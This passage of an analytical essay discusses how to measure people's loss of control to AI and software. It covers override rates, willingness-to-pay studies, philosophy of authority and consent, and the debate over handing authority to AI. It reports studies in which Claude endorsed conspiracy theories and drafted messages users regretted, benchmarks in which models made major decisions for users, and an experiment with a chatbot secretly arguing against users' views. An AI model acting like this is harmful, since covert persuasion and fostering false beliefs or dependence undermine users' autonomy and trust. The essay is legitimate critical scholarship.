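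The assumption that both groups benefit equally is doubtful, because voters tend to choose policies that suit themselves. For example, a canton's citizens can vote to make naturalisation harder. Culture is another problem, since direct democracy is generally stronger in German-speaking cantons. In 2008 David Dorn and colleagues used newer data, adjusted for language and religion, and found no robust link between direct democracy and satisfaction. Comparing neighbours within a canton reduces the cultural problem but doesn't remove it if local culture affects citizens and foreigners differently.

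Even if Frey and Stutzer are right, their method can detect a say only when people notice that they have it. It would record no loss for the applicant who never learned that the officers had stopped reading files.

### Whether the prices can be trusted

The sums in the experiments are tiny. In the online study by Freundt and colleagues, ten points were worth less than a penny. The average participant would pay under seven pence to choose, and the median was 12 points, or about one penny. People might pay that much out of curiosity or to avoid boredom. In the Zurich experiment the value of choosing rose with the stakes, which is some reassurance, but doubling a payoff of a few francs doesn't show how much people would value choosing when the decision concerns a home or an operation.

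If a year in a council flat were worth £5,000 to an applicant (an invented figure), control over getting it would be worth £835 to her by the Zurich percentage and £250 by the 2026 percentage. Neither amount is really her price, because the experiments measure what people pay to keep a decision they already hold about their own money, and she never held the decision about the flat. The experiments apply better to the case of the sister whose brother secretly answered her post.

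The price people put on control may also depend on how much they already have. Freundt and colleagues point out that their method measures only the value of one additional choice. That value may be very low for someone who makes decisions all day, while someone whose landlord, employer and benefits office decide everything might pay a lot for one more choice. But people with little control could also pay less for it, because they may get used to having none.

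They also suggest that being offered the option to delegate may itself change how people feel. Someone who would pay to keep a choice when asked to give it up might have been just as content if a stranger had quietly made it for them from the start. The experiment can't show which situation leaves that person better off, so it doesn't fully rule out the sceptic's view that the sister lost nothing as long as she didn't know.

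The experimenters made people actually pay, but studies of things nobody buys usually have to ask hypothetical questions, and the answers can barely change with the amount on offer. In an American study in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people answering such questions are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. If researchers asked residents what they would pay to keep humans in charge of 100 housing decisions a year, or of 10,000, they might well get the same answer to both.

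The price people give also depends on how the question is asked. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and not to others, the owners typically wanted about $7 to sell, while the others would pay only about $3. Asking applicants what they would pay for a human decision treats it as something they have to buy, while asking what they would accept to give it up treats it as already theirs. So before measuring anything, the researcher again has to set a baseline by deciding what people are entitled to.

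Asking what people would pay also favours those with money. A family that can't afford rent might offer £5 for a human decision because £5 is all it can spare, while a wealthy applicant for a planning permit could offer £500 for a hearing she cares about less. Asking what people would accept to give up control avoids that limit, but poverty still affects the answer, since a family in need may accept a small sum for something it values highly.

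### Whether to price a right at all

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that people answer as consumers when asked what they would pay, but as citizens when asked what the law should be. He once asked his students about a plan to build a ski resort in a Californian wilderness. Most would have enjoyed skiing there, but nearly all thought it would be wrong to build the resort. Nobody could find out whether their opinion about the wilderness was correct by adding up what they would pay for ski passes. Similarly, a voter who would sell her vote for £50 can consistently think that vote-selling should be illegal, because the law protects other voters as well as her.

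This is a convincing objection to letting prices decide who should have a right. If a developer would pay more than residents to make a planning decision, it doesn't follow that the developer should make it. The objection is weaker when someone has already lost control of a decision and a court has to choose a remedy. Courts award damages for broken legs without letting anyone buy the right to break them. In 1972 Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished legal rules that forbid the sale of an entitlement from rules that make anyone who destroys it pay its value. A legal system can use both for the same right, for example by compensating someone for a lost vote while banning the sale of votes.

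Even then, it is not obvious what price a court should use. More than a quarter of the participants in the 2026 study would have paid to lose their choice. An award based on the average of 5 percent would compensate these people for losing something they wanted to lose, and would give too little to the majority who valued choosing at 14 percent on average. A judge could ask each claimant, but once a lawsuit has begun, every claimant has a reason to say they valued the choice.

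### Dignity in official cost-benefit guidance

Governments face the same difficulty when they decide whether a rule is worth its cost. In the United States, Executive Order 13563, which President Obama signed in 2011, allows agencies to consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify and to discuss them in words. These values include "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". Autonomy is not on the list, though an official could probably treat some losses of autonomy as losses of dignity.

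The White House budget office gives more detailed instructions in a document called Circular A-4. It revised them in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version. In that version, protecting privacy and permitting more personal freedom are acceptable reasons for an agency to make a rule. When an agency can't put a value on a benefit, the office suggests working out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

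The Justice Department used this method in 2010 for rules that gave wheelchair users more room in public toilets. It could estimate the cost of building larger rooms and the time users would save, but not the value of independence or of avoiding humiliation. For one type of toilet, it calculated that the rule would be worthwhile if users valued those benefits at about five cents a visit, which few people would consider too much.

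A city could do the same calculation for its housing office. If it cost £300,000 a year to have officers read every file properly, that would be £30 for each of the 10,000 applications. Councillors would have to decide whether a real chance to persuade an officer is worth £30 to an applicant, after accounting for any mistakes the officers would prevent or cause. They might disagree about that, but they would not need to know the exact value of control.

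British guidance offers a more ambitious method. In 2021 the Treasury allowed officials to value a one-point change in a person's life satisfaction for a year, on a scale of 0 to 10, at about £13,000. If losing a human decision-maker lowered the satisfaction of 10,000 applicants by a hundredth of a point each for a year, the loss would come to £1.3 million. But answers to such questions vary so much from person to person that even a survey of every applicant could not reliably distinguish a loss of that size from no loss at all.

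## How lost control could be measured apart from results

Happiness surveys, and experiments on what people would pay to keep a choice, measure how much people value having a say, not how much say they have. Sceptics think there is nothing else to measure, because if two offices give applicants equally good answers, "control" doesn't name any further observable difference between them. A city could check that claim with files it already has.

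### Who prevails in a disagreement

Suppose a city asks its housing officers to write down their own decision on each of 1,000 files before they see the software's recommendation. After seeing it, they make the final decision as usual. A second city does the same.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Files judged blind | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Officers disagree with the software | 150 | 12 |
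| Officers disagree and prevail | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of disagreements that officers keep | 7% | 83% |

The override rate combines how often officers disagree with the software and how often they prevail when they do, and only how often they prevail bears directly on control. Two offices can have the same override rate if officers in the first often disagree but nearly always give way, while officers in the second seldom disagree but nearly always get their way. A manager who tracked only the override rate would think officers had the same control in both offices.

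Twelve disagreements is a small sample, so the second office's long-run share could plausibly be from 55 to 95 percent. The first office's share is unlikely to be above 12 percent, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The two offices could make the same number of mistakes even though officers keep 7 percent of their disagreements in one and 83 percent in the other. Sceptics are therefore wrong that nothing is left to measure once results are set aside. They can still argue that the lower figure leaves nobody worse off, and the measurement can't settle that.

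The share also can't show whether the officers in the first office were wise to give way in 140 files. The office either grants or refuses each application, so either the officer or the software was right each time. If the software was right in 130 of the 140, giving way prevented 130 mistakes and caused 10. If it was right in only 40, giving way prevented 40 mistakes and caused 100. In both cases, the officers hold to their own view in 7 percent of disagreements. Telling the cases apart requires establishing the correct answers, which means measuring results. A high share isn't reassuring by itself, since the officers in the second office may have been wrong in all ten files where they insisted.

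Knowing why officers give way would also help. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct the system's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If officers can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a page of reasons to reject it, the city could drop the written requirement for a month. If officers then stood by their own judgement more often when they disagreed with the system, the paperwork was part of the reason they had been giving way.

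One drawback of having officers judge blind is that the test makes them read files they may have stopped reading. It shows what they would have thought if they had read the files, so in an office where nobody opens them, it can find disagreement that didn't exist in practice.

Officers may also come to think like the software. Suppose an office's blind disagreements fell from 150 to 12 over three years, while its officers still prevailed in 10. The share of disagreements they won would rise from 7 to 83 percent, even though they might be judging less independently. Comparing them with officers who had never used the software would help to show whether that had happened.

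These figures measure only how much say the officers had. Applicants had, at most, a chance to persuade them. A city could test whether applicants have that chance by giving officers the same file with and without an explanation from the applicant that the rules allow officers to consider. If the explanations never change a decision, applicants have no real chance to persuade the officers.

### What a conversation can reveal

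Bengio and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI. They divide it into authenticity, meaning that people's values and motives are really their own, and agency, meaning the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on their choices. Both depend on competence. Counting whose choices prevail measures agency but shows little about authenticity, which people who confide in chatbots may be more at risk of losing.

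People who use chatbots don't write down their own judgement before asking, so a transcript contains what they asked for and what they got, but not what they would have thought or done alone. *Who's in Charge?* describes an attempt to estimate people's loss of control from transcripts anyway. Two of its four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

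They took about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models do the reading. One model discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A more capable model then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion:

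- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude. Asking it to say whether one is a good person is moderate, and trusting only its ethical guidance is severe.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over actions that express their values, such as what to write to a partner. It is severe if they hand over many decisions in different parts of their life.

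The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

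A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compared it to the position of a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what patients understand about their own health, and could therefore disempower them. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient would consider their best interest.

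Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Rates were much higher for conversations about personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software development, which made up around 40 percent of the total.

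Signs that a distortion had actually occurred were even rarer. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. They found no signs of actual value judgement distortion. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to come back and tell Claude.

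The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which is relevant to whether losing control is still a harm when people give it up willingly. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, because its users had, or because different people were leaving ratings.

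All these percentages depend on how well the model graded the conversations. The researchers checked this by comparing its grades with one person's on 50 conversations, using seven scales covering the three distortions and four warning signs, such as emotional attachment. The model gave the same grade as the person 74 percent of the time and was within one step 96 percent of the time. Being within one step is fairly easy on a four-step scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one step in all but the severe cases.

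The check was also too small for such rare events. The 0.076 percent comes to about 1,140 severe cases among the 110,000 conversations that the model graded. If the model had wrongly marked one in 200 of those conversations as severe, its mistakes would account for about 550 cases, nearly half the total. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss that error rate. The 8 percent figure for relationships has a different weakness, because it would include any mild case that the model mistook for a moderate one. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

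Their definition leaves out most lost skills and mere deference. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where they want to go, so the researchers don't count them as disempowered. They would count a lost skill only if people needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Children properly defer to their parents, and some adults choose to let another person decide for them, so the researchers count deference as disempowering only if it leads to one of the three distortions.

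This makes the definition a poor fit for cases where people lose control and nothing else. Suppose someone knowingly lets a chatbot answer all their messages for years, and it always answers as they would have done. Under the definition, this person is not disempowered. But the grading model would probably still flag the conversations for potential action distortion, because they don't show whether the answers match what the person would have written. The measure of potential is therefore a better guide to control than the definition, because it includes surrendered decisions that the definition leaves out.

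### Testing the assistant

Researchers can also test how AI assistants respond when someone is about to hand over a decision. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's agency. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated how well they worked as tests, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply out of ten by deducting points for listed faults.

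| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
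| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, for example as a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting users' odd values. They scored 59.5 percent on leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's models scored 17.8 percent. Newer models were not reliably better. Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 90 percent on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 percent.

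The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for an individual person's agreement with the average of the others. So o3 is a reasonable stand-in for average opinion, but people differ a good deal about which replies support agency. Nolan made a similar complaint about judges and autonomy.

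Some of the scoring also reflects a particular view of what control is. For example, the model loses points for choosing between two jobs for a user, even though the user asked it to choose. Sturgeon and colleagues think the test should show, among other things, this conflict between pleasing users and supporting their agency. They warn against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency or as a target for developers.

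Each of their tests is a single message, so they can't show what happens when a user keeps pushing. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six exchanges. Their 809 criteria come from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, and cover health, law, money and relationships as well as agency. Claude Sonnet 5 played teenagers and adults who tried to get the tested model to make a mistake, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged all 48,540 conversations.

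The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7 percent of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 percent of those that tested for it. For criteria on agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0 and 43.9 percent, and for learning they were 45.9 and 16.3 percent. In one conversation, the simulated user was choosing between a secure job with few prospects and a more promising one that meant moving away from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, first suggested a way to compare them. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, it went back to discussing the trade-offs.

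The scores do not measure how often models behave like this in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make them fail. Some criteria may also be faulty. All ten models failed every test of whether they avoided intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the criteria and the judging before attributing this entirely to the models. When several outside experts rated the same conversations, Luna agreed with the majority 83.3 percent of the time. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 44 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the criterion.

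Both benchmarks measure how models behave. Many of ImpactBench's criteria are about wellbeing, but even those don't measure whether anyone is better off. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that a model can pass a test for supporting agency without making any user more autonomous. A real user might have ignored Terra's advice about the job or already decided to stay. To measure control, researchers would have to ask real people which job they prefer before they consult the model, then find out which one they take.

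### How much involvement workers want

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations to rate tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, on a Human Agency Scale. At H1, the AI does the task alone. At H3, person and AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. Then 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement the same tasks required with current technology.

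In 47 of the occupations, workers chose H3 most often. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9 percent of tasks, and workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5 percent.

Shao and colleagues take this to mean that workers want more agency than the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who expects the AI to make mistakes would choose a high level even if she would gladly give up the task. Among workers who voiced worries in interviews, 45 percent mentioned distrust of the AI's accuracy or reliability. Only 16.3 percent mentioned its lack of human qualities, a category that included wanting to keep making decisions themselves.

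The scale also measures involvement, which is different from control. A housing officer who types every detail of a file into the software and sends out whatever answer it gives is continuously involved but decides nothing. Her head of department, who reads one summary a month but can switch the system off, is barely involved and has a lot of control. Shao and colleagues say that higher levels are not inherently better. A survey could measure lost control more closely by asking the same workers every year who has the final word on each task and who they think should.

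### Whether people can still do the work

Officers who win every disagreement with the software today may still be unable to take the decisions back if they can't make them without it. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was 6 percent lower three months after AI support was introduced.

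*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that experienced doctors' detection rate for these growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 percent before their clinics began using AI routinely to 22.4 percent afterwards. Describing this drop of six percentage points as "6 percent" understates it, because the rate fell by about a fifth.

The study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, and critics have raised serious objections to it. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their looking. Neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths showed a statistically significant fall. This is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although a fall can be real without being statistically significant.

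If the finding is right, the doctors lost skill but kept control, since they had the same authority as before over where to look and what to remove. But authority, like a city's right to cancel its contract, is less useful to people who can no longer do the work. A test of skill can therefore help to show whether people have delegated a decision or ceded it. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual measures of task success for missing this, because they capture the immediate output and not the capability or judgement people have after repeated use.

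A housing office could set aside a large stock of old files with settled answers and test its officers each year on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, with the recommendations switched off. Drawing every test from the same stock would avoid the colonoscopy study's problem of comparing different patients. If officers got 5 percent wrong in the first year and 12 percent in the fourth, the council would know it could not safely cancel the contract at short notice. Bengio and colleagues mention periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills" as ways for organisations to detect over-reliance on AI.

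An office's officers could do well on the old files and still stick to their own decision in only 7 percent of the cases where they disagree with the software. They would be able to decide applications themselves but would rarely go against the software's advice.

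## Whether willing surrender cancels the harm

Nobody makes the housing officers accept the software's advice, and most people who hand a decision to an AI system do so gladly. They save time and often get a better answer. If they gave up control willingly, they seem to have no grounds for complaint.

### The case that consent ends the complaint

The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means that a willing person suffers no legal injury, so a boxer can't sue his opponent over a fair punch. The CJEU reasoned similarly in *Brillen Rottler* when it held that someone whose own decision caused him to lose control of his data gets no compensation.

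A punch still hurts a boxer who agreed to the fight. Feinberg accepted a version of the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which he took to mean that a person who consents is not wronged. For Feinberg, a harm must both set back someone's interests and wrong them, so the punch sets back the boxer's interests without harming him. If a harm is just a change that leaves someone worse off, the punch does harm the boxer, and consent only takes away his right to complain.

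Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A housing officer who agrees to make fewer decisions can't consent on behalf of the families whose files she no longer reads. At most, those families consented by voting for the council.

A different argument is that choosing an adviser is a use of one's autonomy. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff denied this about authority, claiming that nobody can accept another's authority and remain morally autonomous. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) contrasts his claim with the work of Joseph Raz, who disagreed, arguing that people who follow an authority, like people who take advice, still rely on their own judgement about whom to follow. Someone who knows she is bad at reading contracts, and lets her lawyer decide which ones she signs, is using her judgement well.

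### Raz's test of authority

Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006) concerns what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- **Normal justification:** people act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority than if they don't.
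- **Dependence:** the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.
- **Independence:** the matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Unlike advice, a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, so officers who approve recommendations unread are treating the software as an authority. The normal justification condition seems to support them, since mistakes fell from 500 to 480 a year.

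But Raz thought an authority could be legitimate on some matters and not on others. For example, a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applications involve a disability. Officers would get 60 of those wrong and the software 90, while on the other 9,000 officers would get 440 wrong and the software 390. If officers decided the disability cases and followed the software on the rest, the office would make 450 mistakes, fewer than either would make alone. The software's better average therefore doesn't justify handing over every decision.

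Willingness plays a small part in Raz's account of legitimate authority. As Kirby explains, consent generally can't justify an authority that fails Raz's other conditions, though it may tip the balance in marginal cases. For example, an astrologer doesn't gain legitimate authority over a man's finances just because the man happily hands them over. Raz's account therefore supports many handovers to AI on the grounds that they serve people, rather than because people make them gladly.

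### Deciding for oneself, even badly

The independence condition protects some decisions even when someone else would make them better. Imagine that 70 percent of couples matched by a program stay happily married, compared with 55 percent of couples who choose each other. A woman could know this and still have good reason to choose her own husband. On Raz's view, people partly create what is valuable in their lives through their commitments and relationships, and they can't do that if someone else makes the commitments for them.

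This argument answers the sceptic because it gives a reason to keep a decision that doesn't depend on getting a better result. But it is vague about how much worse a result is acceptable. If the figures were 95 percent and 5 percent, many people would want the program to choose. The argument also gives housing officers little reason to keep their decisions, since they are not shaping their own lives when they decide where other people live. It applies more strongly to someone who lets a chatbot write all her love letters, because she gives up more control over her own life.

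Raz also wrote that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby argues that this conflicts with other parts of Raz's work. Following an authority preserves self-reliance only if people have reliable grounds for believing it is legitimate. But Raz wanted governments to promote good lives even for citizens with mistaken ideas about what is good, and those citizens may not believe that the government serves them. Kirby thinks Raz has to give up one of these claims.

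Anyone who defends handing decisions to AI as an exercise of autonomy relies on the claim about self-reliance, and so must accept the requirement of reliable belief. The officers may have met this requirement in the first year, when they still compared recommendations with files. By the third year, they would probably not notice if an update made the recommendations worse.

Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the test fails to identify when a democracy is legitimate. If a foreign civil service would write better tax laws than a country's own parliament, for instance, the normal justification condition counts in favour of obeying the foreign civil service. Most citizens would think it also matters whether the laws come from their own parliament. Raz could reply that independence covers nations as well as individuals, but then he would need to explain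 how a decision can be a person's own when they have only one vote among millions.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that the principle of freedom doesn't require letting a man sell himself as a slave. Mill would normally leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves, because a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, which defeats the purpose of leaving him free to choose.

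Mill's argument against voluntary slavery is hard to limit. *John Stuart Mill*, an introduction to his views in a University of Utah archive on the ethics of suicide, points out that Mill never says whether the principle also rules out suicide, which ends a person's liberty more completely than slavery does. People also make smaller commitments they can't undo, such as having children, and nobody thinks their consent was invalid. Feinberg's preferred reason for refusing to enforce slave contracts was more practical, because he thought a court could hardly ever be confident that the man had chosen freely.

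Mill's argument may be more useful on less extreme agreements. He suggests that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any agreement that is not about money. This would still let people hand decisions to an AI system, but it would count against any arrangement that left them unable to change their minds.

### Preferences that adapt

Consent is weaker evidence of what is good for people if they have learned to want only what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox sincerely no longer wants them, because his preference has changed to fit his situation without his noticing. His contentment without grapes is therefore little evidence of whether he would be better off with them. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less,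 which he thinks can be an exercise of autonomy.

Amartya Sen found an example in a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in 40 did, although widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years. Men were paid more for easier work and only they could be promoted, but Jayamma saw this as simply how things were.

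In a milder case, a man who has relied on AI to write his difficult letters for five years may sincerely have no wish to write one himself. Users give above-average ratings to conversations that have the potential to disempower them, which could mean that the help is good for them or that they have adapted to needing it.

Nussbaum's solution is to ask what people are able to do, not how satisfied they are. Her list of central capabilities includes control over one's political and material environment, but she doesn't insist that people use every capability. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. In the same way, a man who lets a chatbot write his letters still has the capability if he could start writing them himself again tomorrow.

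Dismissing people's contentment as adaptation can be condescending. People can adapt in ways that are good for them, as when someone who goes blind discovers a love of music. A critic who dismisses their contentment also takes another decision away from them, the decision about what they want. Elster's own condition is fairer because it depends on whether people would still want the same thing if they were free to do otherwise.

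People can also give up without their preferences adapting. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a big AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he would have preferred a different outcome but saw no alternative except possibly extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this attitude is widespread in the industry and calls it a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share an intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not a belief that it is good. Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture the Crimson covered, presents this as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. Someone who goes along with a handover because it seems inevitable has hardly consented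 to it.

### Agreeing to each step

People can also agree to every step of a handover without agreeing to the end result. Suppose the housing office starts with 25 experienced officers, and the council approves one change at the start of each year.

| Year | Change | Saving per year | Cost of undoing it within the year | Cost of undoing it after year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officers see the recommendation before they read the file | £50,000 | £10,000 | £150,000 |
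| 2 | The software drafts the reasons for each decision | £80,000 | £20,000 | £200,000 |
| 3 | New officers no longer learn to decide without the software | £40,000 | £40,000 | £500,000 |
| 4 | Ten officers leave and the office doesn't replace them | £400,000 | £150,000 | £900,000 |
| 5 | The vendor's database replaces the city's | £60,000 | £80,000 | £250,000 |

If anyone had asked at the start, the councillors would have rejected any plan that would cost more than £1 million to reverse. Nobody asked, because no single change would cost more than £150,000 to undo promptly. Undoing every change promptly would have cost only £300,000 in total. But by the end of the fifth year, taking the decisions back would cost £2 million.

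The harm grew because each change made the earlier ones harder to undo. In the first year, 25 people who had always made their own decisions could have gone back the following Monday to reading the file first. Five years later there are 15 officers, some of whom have never decided a case unaided, and the records are in someone else's format. Nobody deceived the councillors, but they voted only on the five changes and never on their combined effect.

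The councillors have grounds to complain because the plan exceeds their limit, even though the city has saved £1.55 million by then and will save another £630,000 every year. If they would have accepted the whole plan with all the figures in front of them, they would have little to complain about. A newly elected council that wants officers to decide again may be unable to afford it, and its members never voted for any of the changes.

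The philosopher Warren Quinn described an extreme version in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can permanently turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always has a reason to accept. Eventually he is in agony and would give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn's advice was to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. The council could do that by setting its £1 million limit before the first vote and having someone estimate the cost of reversal every year.

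Competition may make it difficult to refuse a handover. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon. He argues that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations which embrace the machines' future do better. He thinks they end up "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goal.

### Hidden persuasion that barely worked

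Nobody can agree to influence they don't know about, except in a very general way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect of such influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

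Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an open attempt to persuade them.

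Suppose a company did the same thing to a million ordinary users without telling them. Support for the policy would shift by about 10,000 people, and nobody could identify them. The sceptic would say that practically everyone else has lost nothing, and that those who changed their minds have lost something only if their new opinion serves them worse. Keren-Paz's conditions for compensation would also exclude most of them, because he requires an irreversible result and people can change their minds again. Justice Or's reasoning in *Daaka* is more favourable to the users. He compensated a patient for the way doctors obtained her consent even though he thought she would have agreed anyway, so users might have a claim whether or not the chatbot changed their minds.

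Economists would have trouble measuring what users would pay to avoid the hidden arguments, because users who never find out about them don't reveal a price, and those who do may name one based on how angry they are.

The experiment is more awkward for republicans, who object to the company's power over its users, because that power turned out to be very small. Republicans can reply that a company could do more with a chatbot than argue about one policy for eight weeks. It could also leave out facts or misreport the news. That is true, but then their complaint has to be about those other powers.

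The clearest objection comes from Raz's requirement of independence from manipulation, since trying to manipulate someone insults that independence even if the attempt fails. It is less clear whether the hidden chatbot manipulated anyone. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. The chatbot offered arguments but concealed that it had an aim.

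The open conversation had about 20 times the effect on the yes-or-no question, but it is much easier to defend because people could tell what the chatbot was trying to do. So the size of an influence is a poor guide to whether it wrongs anyone. If the other influence did wrong the million users, a token award would probably be more appropriate than compensation.

### The dispute of November 2026

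In November 2026, leaders of the big AI companies argued publicly about a handover on a much larger scale. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. People who take this view argue that once statistics show that software drives more safely, it makes sense for people to drive much less, if at all, which is essentially Raz's normal justification condition.

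Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society should turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions. That exception closely resembles the independence condition. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

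Rival executives had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

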